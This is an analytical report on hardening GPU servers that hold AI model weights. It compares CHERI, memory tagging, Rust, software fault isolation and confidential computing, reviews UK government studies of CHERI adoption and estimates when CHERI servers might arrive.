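The strongest argument for tagging on a GPU host is that it works with closed software. *CHERI-D* (2026) counts compatibility with ordinary 64-bit Arm programs as an important advantage of MTE. NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries could therefore stay in the same process as everything else, and the processor could check their accesses to tagged heap buffers without NVIDIA having to rebuild them. The driver would presumably have to strip the tags before giving addresses to the GPU, and nobody appears to have published a test of this.

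MTE's other attraction is its speed. Meignan--Masson and colleagues put its average overhead on databases at 5–10%, against 20–60% for CHERI. The CHERI range fits LevelDB better than the other databases they tested. They also point out that current compilers and other tools fully support MTE, so developers barely have to change how they build and deploy software.

Tagging has more overhead than CHERI in some respects. Its four-bit labels, one for every 16 bytes, take up 3.1% of memory, or 32 GB on a host with 1 TB, compared with 8 GB for CHERI's validity tags. The allocator also has to label the whole object, so a 64 MB staging buffer needs about 4.2 million labels, whereas a CHERI allocator sets the bounds once.

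Speed also depends on the mode. In synchronous mode, the processor reports a bad access exactly where it happens. Asynchronous mode is faster, but the processor reports the error later, when an over-read may already have copied a key.

#### Apple's and the x86 vendors' versions

Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17. It runs Arm's memory tagging in synchronous mode, and adds memory allocators that keep different types of data apart and measures to stop attackers from learning the tags. This is the strongest evidence that a large manufacturer will turn tagging on for everyone. However, Apple controls the processor, the operating system and much of the software on its phones, whereas no company controls all of these on a server with NVIDIA GPUs.

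Intel and AMD are working on a shared memory-tagging design called ChkTag. Evangelista's Intel announcement, *ChkTag*, describes it as a single specification for all x86 processors. It is meant for kernels, hypervisors and server firmware as well as applications, according to OSnews' *Intel AMD to bring memory tagging to x86 at some point*, so it could cover most of the software on a GPU host.

HWCooling's *Intel and AMD agree on future of x86 CPUs* reports that programs with ChkTag will still run on older processors, without the protection. The companies seem to have kept this convenience from MPX. Unlike MPX, ChkTag has the backing of both x86 manufacturers. It still has no release date, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel celebrate first anniversary of x86 alliance* notes that neither company is obliged to ship it by any particular time. Intel began preparing Linux for it in 2026, according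 to Phoronix's *Intel adapting Linux's LAM in preparing for ChkTag*.

### Rewriting in Rust

Rust needs no new processor, and in Li and colleagues' count of driver flaws, it would have prevented more of the flaws than CHERI with revocation. It also prevents many errors from occurring, so operators see fewer crashes.

Rust is limited by the work of rewriting existing C and C++ code, which CHERI mostly avoids. *CHERI under Fault Injection* calls this compatibility with existing code CHERI's most significant advantage over Rust. AI systems that translate code could reduce that advantage.

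On a GPU host, an operator could rewrite the request parser and the scheduler in Rust, but not NVIDIA's closed libraries. A Rust server that loads those libraries shares its address space with them, and the compiler cannot check what they do. An overflow in a CUDA library can therefore overwrite the Rust program's data, including its pointers. An overflow in Rust code marked "unsafe", which turns off some of the compiler's rules, can do the same damage. Tong adds that Rust's run-time checks slow programs down, and that researchers have shown Rust programs to be vulnerable to some side-channel attacks.

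CHERI could check the code that Rust cannot, so a host might use both. If most new software is written in Rust, however, chip makers have less C and C++ code to protect and less reason to add capabilities.

### Software isolation

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), from researchers at Stanford, confines a library without special hardware. The compiler reserves some registers and adds instructions that keep every memory access inside the library's region. The library runs in the same process as the program that calls it, and switching between them takes tens of cycles, often 100 times faster than switching between processes.

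The developers report an overhead of about 7% on a standard benchmark for Arm processors, or 2% if LFI confines only writes (Phoronix's *LLVM Merges x86 LFI "Lightweight Fault Isolation" Target For In-Process Sandboxing*). The 2% version lets the library read anything in the process, so it would not keep weights secret. LLVM already included the Arm version, and the developers have now merged an x86-64 version into LLVM 23.

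LFI suits the image library in the earlier example. An attacker who took over the library could read images and anything else in its region, but not the server's keys or the mapped weights. LFI offers part of what CHERI compartments are meant to provide, on processors that operators already own.

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) does not check bounds inside a sandbox's memory region. If an image library decodes two customers' images in the same region, an over-read can still copy data from one image into the other customer's reply. The compiler has to add LFI's protections, so an operator cannot apply them to CUDA's binaries. Even if NVIDIA built those binaries with LFI, compromised code in them could still misuse the GPU's command queues, as it could from a CHERI compartment.

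### Confidential computing

Confidential computing accepts that an attacker may control the host and tries to limit the damage. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read it. Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, the model's owner checks a signed record of the hardware and the loaded code, similar to a root of trust's boot record.

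Confidential computing has to include the GPU, because the weights end up in its memory. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support it, in July 2023, and the Blackwell generation also encrypts traffic between GPUs. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. RAND's requirements for SL4 include a key that never leaves the protected environment and audited code that can output only the model's responses.

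In theory, this removes more of the attack surface than CHERI does. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the host's kernel, container toolkit or hypervisor would get only encrypted data, whether the flaw was a memory error or a logic error. CHERI would not stop the logic errors.

The protected virtual machine still has its own kernel, GPU driver and inference server. The request parser's over-read would still leak the key, because the program that reads the key is allowed to see it. CHERI, tagging or Rust inside the virtual machine would stop that over-read, so they mostly complement confidential computing.

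Current products also have gaps. According to elsiejang1, the H100 protects its memory with access controls rather than encryption, sends some control data unencrypted, and may leak information through the timing of transfers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protected virtual machines. As of October 2025, Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing on the chip, and Amazon's public documentation described no equivalent for Trainium. A model that runs on several kinds of accelerator is only as safe as the least secure of them.

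### What an operator can use in late 2026

| Protection | Available in servers? | Main gap on a GPU host |
|---|---|---|
| Arm memory tagging | Yes, on some Arm processors, such as Ampere's | Labels can match by chance |
| Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement | No, Apple's own devices only | Not sold for servers |
| ChkTag | No, and no date | No processor has it |
| Rust | Yes, on any server | Closed libraries and unsafe code |
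| LFI | Yes, as a new compiler feature | No checks inside the sandbox, and it needs source code |
| Confidential computing | Yes, with NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell GPUs and a suitable CPU | Flaws inside the protected virtual machine |
| CHERI | No | No server processor has it |

Most servers have x86 processors, so most operators cannot use hardware tagging yet either. The options for hardening a GPU host this year are Rust, LFI and confidential computing.

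### Whether a cheaper protection is good enough

People who expect tagging to win can argue that it gives most customers most of what they want. It always stops the simplest overflows and stops most other memory errors, and existing programs still run with little slowdown. A failed attack also crashes the program, which warns the operator. A chip maker has to please the whole market, and few of its customers expect an attack by 1,000 experts from a foreign state.

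CHERI's supporters reply that an attacker who can keep trying will probably get past tagging eventually. The table shows how this applies to a flaw that tagging misses one time in 16, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 96% |

An operator who shuts down a server after three unexplained crashes limits the risk of a successful attack to 18%. But an attacker who can reach 50 servers might try once on each, and each crash may look like an ordinary fault. An attacker who learns the labels does not need to guess. *Biting the CHERI bullet* lists independence from secrets and probability among the features that set CHERI apart from earlier protections.

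CHERI can also isolate components in compartments. Memory tagging is poorly suited to this because 16 labels are too few to separate many components and hostile code can put any label on a pointer. LFI and separate processes can provide some of this separation, but neither can share a single small object with a library as precisely as a capability can.

CHERI's supporters weaken their case if they overstate its speed. Woodruff (2025), in slides for a RISC-V audience in Tokyo, says CHERI fixes spatial errors "at native speed". This is roughly true of matrix multiplication on Morello, but not of SQLite or QuickJS. A buyer who has read the database comparison will expect CHERI's overhead to be several times that of tagging until someone builds a faster chip.

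Tagging and capabilities can also work together. CHERI-D gives each heap object an 8-bit number to catch use-after-frees, and uses CHERI's bounds to keep attackers from changing that number. A chip maker could in principle ship tagging now and add capabilities later, but it would pay for a second protection after the first had satisfied most of its customers.

Memory tagging is therefore more likely to reduce demand for CHERI than to eliminate it. Operators who must defend against state attackers would still benefit from deterministic bounds checks, but there may be too few of them to fund a new server processor. A company that already sells processors with tagging would need another reason to add capabilities, such as government funding or a government requirement.

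## Digital Security by Design and surveys of CHERI adoption

The British government has tried to create the demand that CHERI lacks. From 2019 to 2025 it ran Digital Security by Design, the programme that paid for the Morello board. It has also funded several studies of who might adopt CHERI.

The programme began when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, asked British companies in 2018 which problems a new industrial fund could help them solve. According to Goodacre (2024), who directed the programme, companies described a market failure that stopped them from introducing technology to block attacks.

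### The market failure

UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) explains why no single company has a commercial reason to act alone. Chip makers will not build hardware that has no software, because nobody would buy it, and developers will not write software for hardware that does not exist. Customers do not ask for either, because most of them are unaware of the risk.

The first two parts apply well to GPU hosts. An AI company that wanted CHERI servers would need a processor from Arm or another designer, a finished Linux port and a new build of CUDA from NVIDIA, and each supplier has reason to wait for the others. The third part applies less well. A company that trains frontier models knows that others want to steal the weights and would bear much of the loss if they succeeded, so it should be more willing to buy CHERI hardware than someone choosing a phone.

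### What the programme paid for

The government announced £70 million for the programme in January 2019 and expected at least £117 million from industry.

| Strand | Public money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype platform | £37.5 million | Morello, led by Arm with Cambridge and Edinburgh |
| Demonstrators | £11.8 million | Six trials by businesses, in areas such as online retail, cars and gas networks |
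| Academic research | £9.6 million | Nine projects |
| Software | £8.2 million | Twenty projects, ten of them small starter projects |
| Social science | £3.6 million | The Discribe Hub, four universities studying why organisations adopt secure technology |
| Technology Access Programme | £1.8 million | Boards, funding and support for companies |
| lowRISC | Not stated | Test boards for CHERIoT |

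The listed sums come to £72.5 million, presumably because other departments added money. About half went to Morello.

The Technology Access Programme ran trials of about six months for six groups of companies. The first five groups used Morello, and the last used lowRISC's Sonata board, which costs £300–400 compared with about $10,000 for Morello. Digital Catapult's *Digital Security by Design programme case study* puts the number of past participants at 51. UKRI also gave Morello boards, without project funding, to Codasip and others.

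The Covid-19 pandemic delayed the programme by nine months. The last group of companies finished in March 2025, and the last academic project had an extension to May.

### The formal evaluation

UKRI hired the consultancy RSM to evaluate the Digital Security by Design programme from 2020 onwards. In its final report, dated July 2025, RSM judged the programme a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs.

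| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private co-investment | £117 million | £238 million |
| Money from other parts of government | £6 million | £30 million |
| New jobs | 100 | 405 |
| Postgraduate degrees | 30 | 54 |
| Companies that rated Morello favourably | 200 | Missed |
| Private investment in products by 2027 | £800 million | Depends on a CHERI chip reaching the market |

Some of these successes are smaller than they first appear. The co-investment includes nearly £132 million that companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on their own related research. Without it, the total is about £106 million, slightly below the target. The degree target covered research degrees (PhDs and MPhils), but the 54 degrees were 31 Master's degrees and only 23 PhDs.

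The missed target of 200 is the closest thing to a measure of demand. RSM had counted only 94 businesses in the whole CHERI community by early 2024, so the programme would have fallen far short even if all of them had liked the board.

RSM also reported that no products based on the programme's technology were on the market. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design, which the main phone operating systems would then support. RSM now considers this unlikely in the medium term, because updating the software would be prohibitively expensive without demand from a major supplier. This also hurts the prospects for CHERI in servers. Arm's server cores share much of their design with its phone cores, so a large order for phones would have paid for part of the work on a server chip.

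The evaluation cannot show how much of this activity the programme caused. RSM and UKRI agreed that they could not form a comparison group, because there were too few projects and no similar ones outside the programme, so RSM relied on documents and interviews. Of the 25 people it interviewed in the final round, 21 had received awards and two were outside experts. The programme's influence on Codasip, for example, is hard to judge because the company first worked with CHERI through a board from UKRI but made its own commercial decision to design a CHERI processor.

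The evaluation also overstates what CHERI can do. It cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world, as an example of downtime that CHERI could reduce. But that software ran in the kernel, where a failed capability check would normally also crash the machine.

### The 2024 market study

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) is a study of potential CHERI adopters that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also commissioned from RSM. RSM searched business databases and found 394 UK firms that might make or use CHERI chips, comprising 114 suppliers and 280 potential users. It interviewed people at 18 companies and received 22 usable survey responses.

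The 394 firms together contribute £196.5 billion to the economy. This figure covers everything the firms do, including making cars and selling phone contracts, so it is not an estimate of the market for CHERI. Without the 19 largest firms, it falls to about £70 billion.

The study is more useful on the order in which industries might adopt CHERI.

| Sector | Likely timing, as of May 2024 | Main obstacle |
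|---|---|---|
| Embedded devices | Possibly 2–3 years | Low profit margins on consumer devices |
| Defence | At least 5 years | Small orders and slow procurement |
| Telecoms networks | At least 5 years | Low profit margins and few equipment suppliers |
| Cars | 5–8 years for new technology in general | Complicated global supply chains |
| Phones and tablets | Unlikely in the near term | Competition for chip space and millions of existing apps |

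RSM concluded that the remaining barriers were largely economic, with adoption depending on whether any customer valued the extra security enough to pay for new chips and software. One telecoms interviewee said, "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money". Research by the Discribe Hub in 2021 suggested that companies tend to prioritize hardware security only when regulation or compliance requires it.

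For a GPU host, economic and technical barriers are harder to separate. Linux for CHERI still lacks functions that a server needs, and RSM's interviewees said that compartments and Linux support needed more work. Funding could solve most of these problems, but a customer cannot yet avoid them by buying a CHERI chip.

The study correctly predicted that embedded devices would come first, since SCI Semiconductor's first microcontrollers appeared in March 2026. It also described Codasip's processor as commercially available, but fourteen months later RSM's evaluation of the programme found that customers could not yet buy it.

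### Servers in the ten-year outlook

The study's chapter on the next ten years projects the growth of whole industries to 2035, assuming that each keeps its past relationship to national economic growth. It does not estimate CHERI chip sales and has no forecast for servers or datacenters. It projects that IT will grow by 65%, but its discussion of IT covers only embedded systems and internet-connected devices.

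RSM reports that datacenters accounted for $78 billion of chip sales in 2022, or 15% of the total, about the same share as cars. It also notes that Intel's x86 designs dominate datacenters, and it found little interest in adding CHERI to x86.

Two remarks about other industries are more relevant to AI companies. One interviewee suggested that automated trading firms might buy CHERI processors, even in very small numbers, because they need both high performance and the best available security. RSM made a similar point about defence, which might need only thousands or tens of thousands of processors. That is too few to interest a chip designer at consumer prices, but defence buyers will pay more for a chip that solves a particular problem.

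RSM estimates that a high-end phone processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. As a rough illustration for AI, suppose a CHERI server processor cost $300 million to develop.

| Processors sold | Development cost per processor | Added cost of a server with two processors | Share of the price of a $300,000 GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 2% |

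An AI company worried about state attackers might accept either increase, although 20% of the price of a GPU server could be several times the price of an ordinary server. The calculation leaves out manufacturing and the work of porting Linux, CUDA and the inference software. It also assumes that a designer would take the risk before anyone placed an order, which is the coordination problem the programme set out to solve.

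### The CHERI Alliance and the 2026 assessment

The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge and the CHERI Alliance now carry on much of the programme's work. The Alliance is a non-profit company that started in February 2024 and launched publicly that November. In its introductory slides, the CHERI Alliance (2026) says its mission is to "drive and promote CHERI as an efficient security standard". A grant and membership fees from industry fund its work.

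The government also funds the CHERI Adoption Programme, which the Alliance runs. Finney, who leads the programme, describes its purpose as a "clear, credible, and independent view" of adoption around the world. The planned outputs are a public report, a separate report for the government and a benchmark that the programme can repeat each year. The programme focuses on measuring adoption, whereas Digital Security by Design paid for hardware and software.

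The first public result appears to be the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026). It found that adoption was growing but consisted mostly of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was progressing faster than hardware, and most organisations still relied on reprogrammable chips, development boards or early microcontroller designs. The barriers it lists include:

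- few chips in production
- incomplete standards and gaps in certification
- fragmented programming tools
- a shortage of skilled people
- limited commercial demand

The finding that software is ahead of hardware does not hold for GPU servers, where CUDA has no CHERI version and the Linux port is unfinished. The assessment lists embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure, defence and research as near-term opportunities. It does not list datacenters, although Finney's slides quote a forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach $1.5 trillion in 2025.

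According to the assessment, Apple, Google and Microsoft have contributed to CHERI, though the assessment's summary does not describe Apple's contribution. Apple could adopt CHERI with less outside help than most companies, but it has already chosen memory tagging for its phones.

### Who answered, and who did not

All three studies depend heavily on people who already work with CHERI.

| | Market study, 2024 | Evaluation, 2025 | Assessment, 2026 |
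|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | DSIT | UKRI | DSIT, through the Alliance's programme |
| Carried out by | RSM | RSM | CHERI Alliance |
| Main evidence | 18 companies interviewed, 22 survey responses | 25 final interviews, project records | Interviews, public sources, technical developments |
| Main weakness | Mostly firms reached through CHERI's supporters | Mostly award recipients | Assessor promotes the technology |

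Only 14 people answered the market study's question about CHERI, and 11 of them had heard of it. In an earlier survey of 76 people in 2022, 26% had at least heard of CHERI and 9% were familiar with it. Supporters of CHERI helped to publicise both surveys, so even the 2022 figures may be too high, and RSM warned that neither survey could measure awareness in the wider market.

The Alliance's claim to independence is weak. Finney, who leads the adoption programme and announced the assessment, sits on the Alliance's nine-person governing board. Other board members come from Codasip, SCI Semiconductor and Capabilities Limited, which all have a commercial interest in CHERI. The University of Cambridge, the National Cyber Security Centre, BT and Google also have seats.

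This bias makes the reports of weak demand and few chips more credible, because people who want CHERI to succeed have reason to report strong demand and imminent products. Their statements that adoption is growing, or that the barriers are normal for a young technology, deserve less weight.

The studies provide much less evidence about AI companies, because they hardly covered them. The market study lists 29 influential firms, including Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Amazon, but not NVIDIA or AMD, nor any company whose main business is AI models. Google, which has taken part in the CHERI work for years, is the main exception. Datacenters are absent from the lists of likely adopters, but this is weak evidence that AI companies would refuse to buy CHERI servers, because the researchers may not have asked them.

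The studies could also miss confidential work. RSM acknowledged that a company might be working on CHERI but unable to tell its interviewers, and a large cloud company designing its own processor would have good reason to keep that work secret. But a server chip would need a Linux port, compilers and firmware, and much of that work would probably appear in public code before the chip went on sale.

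A survey of far fewer than 394 firms could settle the question of CHERI adoption for GPU hosts. Researchers could ask Arm and the largest cloud companies how large an order would justify a CHERI server core, NVIDIA what it would need before porting CUDA, and the leading AI companies how many such servers they would buy and at what extra cost.

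## Forecasts for GPU-attached datacenter servers

The British government's studies give no date for CHERI in servers, with or without GPUs. The closest published forecasts are for things a CHERI server might need, mainly a finished RISC-V standard, and most of the forecasters work on CHERI. The accuracy of their past forecasts is some guide to how reliable the next one will be.

### The RISC-V standard

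RISC-V International formed its CHERI task group in January 2024, according to Kurd (2024), the chief architect at Codasip. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* lists six stages for a specification: planning, development, stabilisation, freezing, a "ratification-ready" stage and publication. The freeze is the stage that matters most to chip makers, because after it the bit patterns that stand for each instruction can change only to fix a serious bug. A company that manufactures a processor before the freeze risks selling hardware that standard compilers do not support.

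The task group's *CHERI Ratification Plan*, approved in December 2024, set the freeze for 15 June 2025 and the final board vote for 28 August. RISC-V International's later version, available only in an unofficial copy, moved the vote to 29 September 2025.

Both dates passed without a freeze. *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the 278-page version 0.9.5 was with the Architecture Review Committee, which has to approve every specification before it freezes. In October the committee was still discussing how to organise and name the parts of the extension (RISC-V International, *RISC-V Tech Journal*). By December the task group called the specification stable but was waiting for the final instruction encodings. The group was also one of 13 that had overrun a two-year limit (RISC-V International, minutes of the *2025-12-10 TSC Overflow Meeting*, 2025).

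In April 2026 version 0.9.7 was under review. Kurd (2026), in *Standardisation Status*, listed changes made in response to the committee's feedback, including simpler error reporting, branch instructions that no longer raise exceptions, and new names for all the instructions. The group still needed a decision on how to declare more than one capability format. On a slide headed "out of date", Kurd thought ratification was more likely in the third quarter of 2026 than the second.

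A late August 2026 copy of RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists no vote this year to freeze or ratify CHERI. It does list a vote to give the task group another year, which closed on 1 July with twenty members in favor, none opposed and three abstaining. Ten other groups were up for the same extension, so CHERI's delay is not unusual for RISC-V. CHERI does not appear to have been ratified by early October.

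The plan allowed 186 days from its approval to the freeze. By 24 August 2026, 621 days had passed, more than three times as long.

If the review ends, the remaining steps should take just under six months, including the wait for a board meeting. The default settings in RISC-V International's planning tool allow 45 days for the committee's approval to freeze, 36 days for compliance checks, final tasks and another approval, 30 days for public review, and 29 days for corrections and a steering committee vote. The later steps may go faster, as they did for the RISC-V server requirements, which the steering committee froze in February 2026 and voted to send to the board in April.

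### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Who made it | Interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ratified in August or September 2025 | CHERI task group, December 2024 | Members include companies that develop CHERI processors | Not frozen by late August 2026 |
| Standard ratified in the third quarter of 2026 | Kurd, April 2026 | Codasip develops CHERI processors | No freeze vote by late August |
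| First CHERIoT chips in 2024 | SCI Semiconductor, 2023 | Sells the chips | First batch in March 2026 |
| Defence and telecoms adoption in at least five years | RSM, May 2024 | Consultancy paid by the government | Too early to judge |

None of these concerns a GPU server. The suppliers' forecasts for much simpler steps have run one to two years late, so it would be reasonable to allow for a similar delay in any date a supplier gives for a CHERI server.

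### What the chip makers have shown

Arm has the most experience with CHERI, since it built Morello, but its newest server processor does not follow from that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm details AGI server CPU with two 70-core N3P chiplets* (2026), Arm will start shipping the processor, called AGI, in late 2026 with up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores. The article covers the cores, caches and memory in some detail and does not mention capabilities. That omission is weak evidence about Arm's plans for later cores, but many buyers will run the processor that ships this winter for several years.

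*[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures* proposes adding CHERI support to LLVM but leaves out Arm's Morello because it is "a prototype, not a commercial product". An Arm server chip with CHERI capabilities would therefore need new compiler work as well as a new core.

Intel and AMD are working together on memory tagging. NVIDIA's researchers have proposed GPU bounds checks that keep ordinary pointers, and the company is porting CUDA to RISC-V hosts without CHERI. These choices show that the companies are investing in work other than CHERI, though none of them rules out capabilities.

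Some CHERI work may not be public. Moore (2024), who leads CHERI's hardware research at Cambridge, wrote that "there is much more activity that is still confidential", though he has an incentive to say so. According to the same slides, Google Research was releasing an open-source machine-learning accelerator with CHERI.

### An estimate, stage by stage

The forecast below is this reference's own estimate, not a published one. It assumes that a company decides in October 2026 to build a CHERI server processor for GPU hosts. No company has announced such a decision, and the timeline begins only when one makes it. The table uses durations from sources where they are available and assumptions for the rest.

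| Stage | Low, years | High, years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified standard | 0.5 | 2 | Planning tool's defaults; the current extension, another like it, and the final steps |
| Server-class core | 1 | 3 | Arm adapted an existing core for Morello in 12 months; high figure assumed |
| Chip design and manufacture | 2 | 3 | Assumed, with two partial checks below |
| Linux and host drivers | 2 | 5 | Arm's hybrid port took about 3.5 years and was incomplete |
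| Accelerator support | 1 | 4 | Assumed, from NVIDIA's RISC-V port |
| First cluster in use | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |

Two recent cases help estimate how long the chip stage will take. RISC-V International ratified the RVA23 profile at the end of 2024 and, in its annual report, expected datacenter hardware based on it in 2026. That is one to two years, for a profile that manufacturers could anticipate. Fujitsu had evaluation samples of its Monaka server processor in August 2026 and plans volume production in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu's Monaka CPU stacks its entire cache on a separate 5nm die* (2026)). Going from working samples to volume production can therefore take from a few months to more than a year on its own.

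The range for accelerator support is wide because operators might be able to run the existing CUDA binary in a compartment, or they might need a CHERI version of CUDA. A CHERI version would be harder to produce than the RISC-V port, which took NVIDIA about three years from first consideration to announcement.

#### Which stages overlap

The stages would take 7 years in the low case and 18 in the high case if done one after another, but several can run at the same time.

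In the low case, engineers start on the core at once and adjust it when the specification freezes, so the core is ready after one year and the standard costs no extra time. The chip takes two more years. Developers port Linux during those two years, on emulators and reprogrammable chips, and finish when the first processors arrive. Half of the accelerator work also happens before then. The path is

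1 (core) + 2 (chip) + 0.5 (rest of the accelerator work) + 0.5 (first cluster) = 4 years,

which gives autumn 2030.

In the high case, the company waits for the ratified standard before it starts the core. Linux work begins with the chip design and runs two years past the first processors, and the accelerator's maker starts only when it can buy a server. The path is

2 (standard) + 3 (core) + 3 (chip) + 4 (accelerator) + 1 (first cluster) = 13 years,

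which gives autumn 2039. Linux is finished two years before the accelerator software, so it does not affect the date.

Converting a fleet would take longer than converting a first cluster. If operators took three years after the software was ready to replace most of their GPU hosts in the low case, and five in the high case, they would finish between spring 2033 and autumn 2043. CHERI on some hosts would not protect weights on hosts without it. An AI company could reasonably keep its most valuable model only on the first cluster, in which case the relevant dates are those for the first cluster.

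The common guess that adoption would take about a decade puts it in 2036. That year is somewhat past the middle of the range for a first cluster, but the evidence doesn't favor it over other years in the range. The range is not a confidence interval, because nobody has measured how often companies start such projects and abandon them.

### What would shorten the path

| Change | First cluster, low case | First cluster, high case |
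|---|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2039 |
| Linux port finished instantly | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2039 |
| Guaranteed order, so core design starts before ratification | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2037 |
| One company prepares the accelerator software and its own Linux during chip design | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2035 |
| Guaranteed order and one company | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2033 |

#### A company that owns the whole stack

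The forecast shortens most for a company that controls the accelerator, its driver and the host's version of Linux, as Google does on its TPU servers. Such a company could maintain its own kernel instead of waiting for mainline Linux to accept the CHERI port. All the host software could then be ready when the processors arrive, which takes four years off the high case.

The company would still need a CHERI core, and one from Arm would avoid the RISC-V standard. An Arm core would also suit operators of NVIDIA GPUs better, since CUDA already runs on Arm hosts. The task group's plan describes the RISC-V design as fully compatible with existing RISC-V programs, but hybrid mode, which runs those programs, is optional in Kurd's 2025 slides. A server maker that left out hybrid mode to save space could not run a closed CUDA library built for ordinary RISC-V.

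#### Procurement rules

A government or large buyer could shorten the initial wait by promising to buy CHERI hardware. The CHERI Research Centre is helping the European standards body ETSI define memory safety and levels of assurance for it, which the Centre describes as a first step towards using such terms in purchasing and regulation. A rule that required deterministic protection for existing C and C++ code would help CHERI because there are few alternatives, but suppliers could probably meet a weaker requirement with Rust or memory tagging.

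No purchasing rule speeds up a factory. In the low case, where a company has already decided to start, a guaranteed order saves nothing.

#### AI-assisted porting

AI systems may do much of the porting. In July 2026 they reportedly rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, in 11 days, a job of 535,496 lines. At that rate, the 115,253 lines that the RISC-V Linux port had added by April 2025 would take less than two and a half days.

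The comparison with Bun makes the Linux port look easier than it would be. A single project controls Bun's code and can accept a rewrite whole, but the Linux changes touch thousands of files, and many maintainers would have to review them. A line count also doesn't measure correctness, and running the program's tests, the usual check, is weak for CHERI. A kernel whose bounds are too wide passes the same tests as one with tight bounds, because ordinary programs don't try to exceed them. Huawei's Linux port ran, but reviewers judged its protection ineffectual. Anyone who used AI for this work would need tests that try to exceed the limits of each capability.

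Even a perfect port of Linux would not change the forecast dates, because a longer sequence of other work sets the date in both cases. AI would also have to speed up work on the accelerator software. If NVIDIA used AI to finish a CHERI version of CUDA within a year of the first processors, and Linux was ready by then, the high case would fall from 13 years to 10, or autumn 2036. Outsiders cannot do the CUDA work because NVIDIA has the source code. AI tools that shortened the design and checking of the processor would matter more in the low case, where the core and chip take three of the four years.

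The same ability also weakens demand for CHERI. If an AI system can port a C program to CHERI in a week, it can perhaps translate the program into Rust in a month, and the Rust version runs on servers that operators already own.

### What would lengthen or end it

The standard depends on very few people. The 2024 plan assigned the simulator, compiler, tests and formal model to Codasip and Cambridge, with SCI Semiconductor also assigned to the compiler. Two named engineers were responsible for the rules for how compiled programs pass capabilities to each other. If Codasip lost interest or ran short of money, the next delay could be longer than the last.

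A frozen standard might also come too early for some buyers. In *CHERI is being standardised*, Moore (2026) considers the basic mechanisms ready but lists faster protection against use-after-free, including coloured capabilities like PICASSO's, as continuing research. The draft RISC-V format has room for far fewer colours than PICASSO used. A server maker might therefore wait for a better format, or use its own and split software between formats. This kind of problem is part of the unresolved question of multiple formats, since CHERIoT's format already differs from the main one.

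CHERI also faces competition within RISC-V, where a separate group is standardising memory tagging. RISC-V International reported that the group's specification had reached internal review in 2025. If tagging reaches RISC-V servers before CHERI does, it could satisfy most customers, as it may on Arm and x86.

The effort to bring CHERI to GPU hosts would end if no company ever placed an order, or if the need for it shrank because accelerators decrypted the weights themselves, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. A lesser risk, illustrated by Intel's MPX, is that the hardware goes on sale but software developers don't use it.

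### The 2028/2029 target

Even the low case falls about nine months after the draft SL5 standard's target period of 2028 to 2029. A first cluster at the end of 2029 would need processors by the end of 2028. If the chip takes two years, a server-class core would have to be finished by the end of 2026. The closest public design, Codasip's X730, is far smaller than a server-class core.

An SL5 plan for those years should therefore not count on CHERI in the GPU host. Planners could keep the option open by writing new host software to compile as pure-capability code and asking suppliers for drivers that could be rebuilt. Both would cost little compared with a new processor.

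Three narrower uses could arrive sooner.

| Use | Possible date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CHERIoT in a root of trust or other security chip | 2027–2029 | A manufacturer that adopts it |
| CHERI gateway in front of GPU servers | 2029–2031 | A chip that runs FreeBSD or Linux |
| CHERI in the baseboard management controller | 2030 or later | The same, and a BMC maker's decision |

These dates are estimates too. The security chip comes first because the core design and a first batch of chips exist. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that SCI has 35 staff and plans to hire 15 more, so a datacenter operator would probably need a larger manufacturer to adopt the design. The British government is also helping to fund SCI's use of Kudu, a faster CHERIoT core, in later chips. The risk of adopting CHERIoT before the RISC-V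 standard is finished is modest because CHERIoT (2025) aims to keep version 2.0, built on the common RISC-V base, compatible with source code written for version 1.0, so companies would have to recompile their firmware but not rewrite it.

A gateway would be a separate computer that accepts connections from the internet, handles their encryption and parses the requests before passing them to ordinary GPU servers. It does not need a GPU, and therefore CUDA, or a top-speed core. The compartmentalised web server that the CHERI Research Centre runs on a Morello board already does part of this job. No suitable chip is on sale yet, though Finney reported that vendors other than SCI had chips in design. If one of those chips followed within two years of a freeze in early 2027, a gateway could be in use in 2029.

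Bounds checks would protect the encryption keys and request parser on the gateway, but the weights would stay on hosts without CHERI. An attacker coming through the gateway would have to exploit a flaw that CHERI does not stop and then break into the host behind it. Attacks through the management network or with a stolen password would bypass the gateway.
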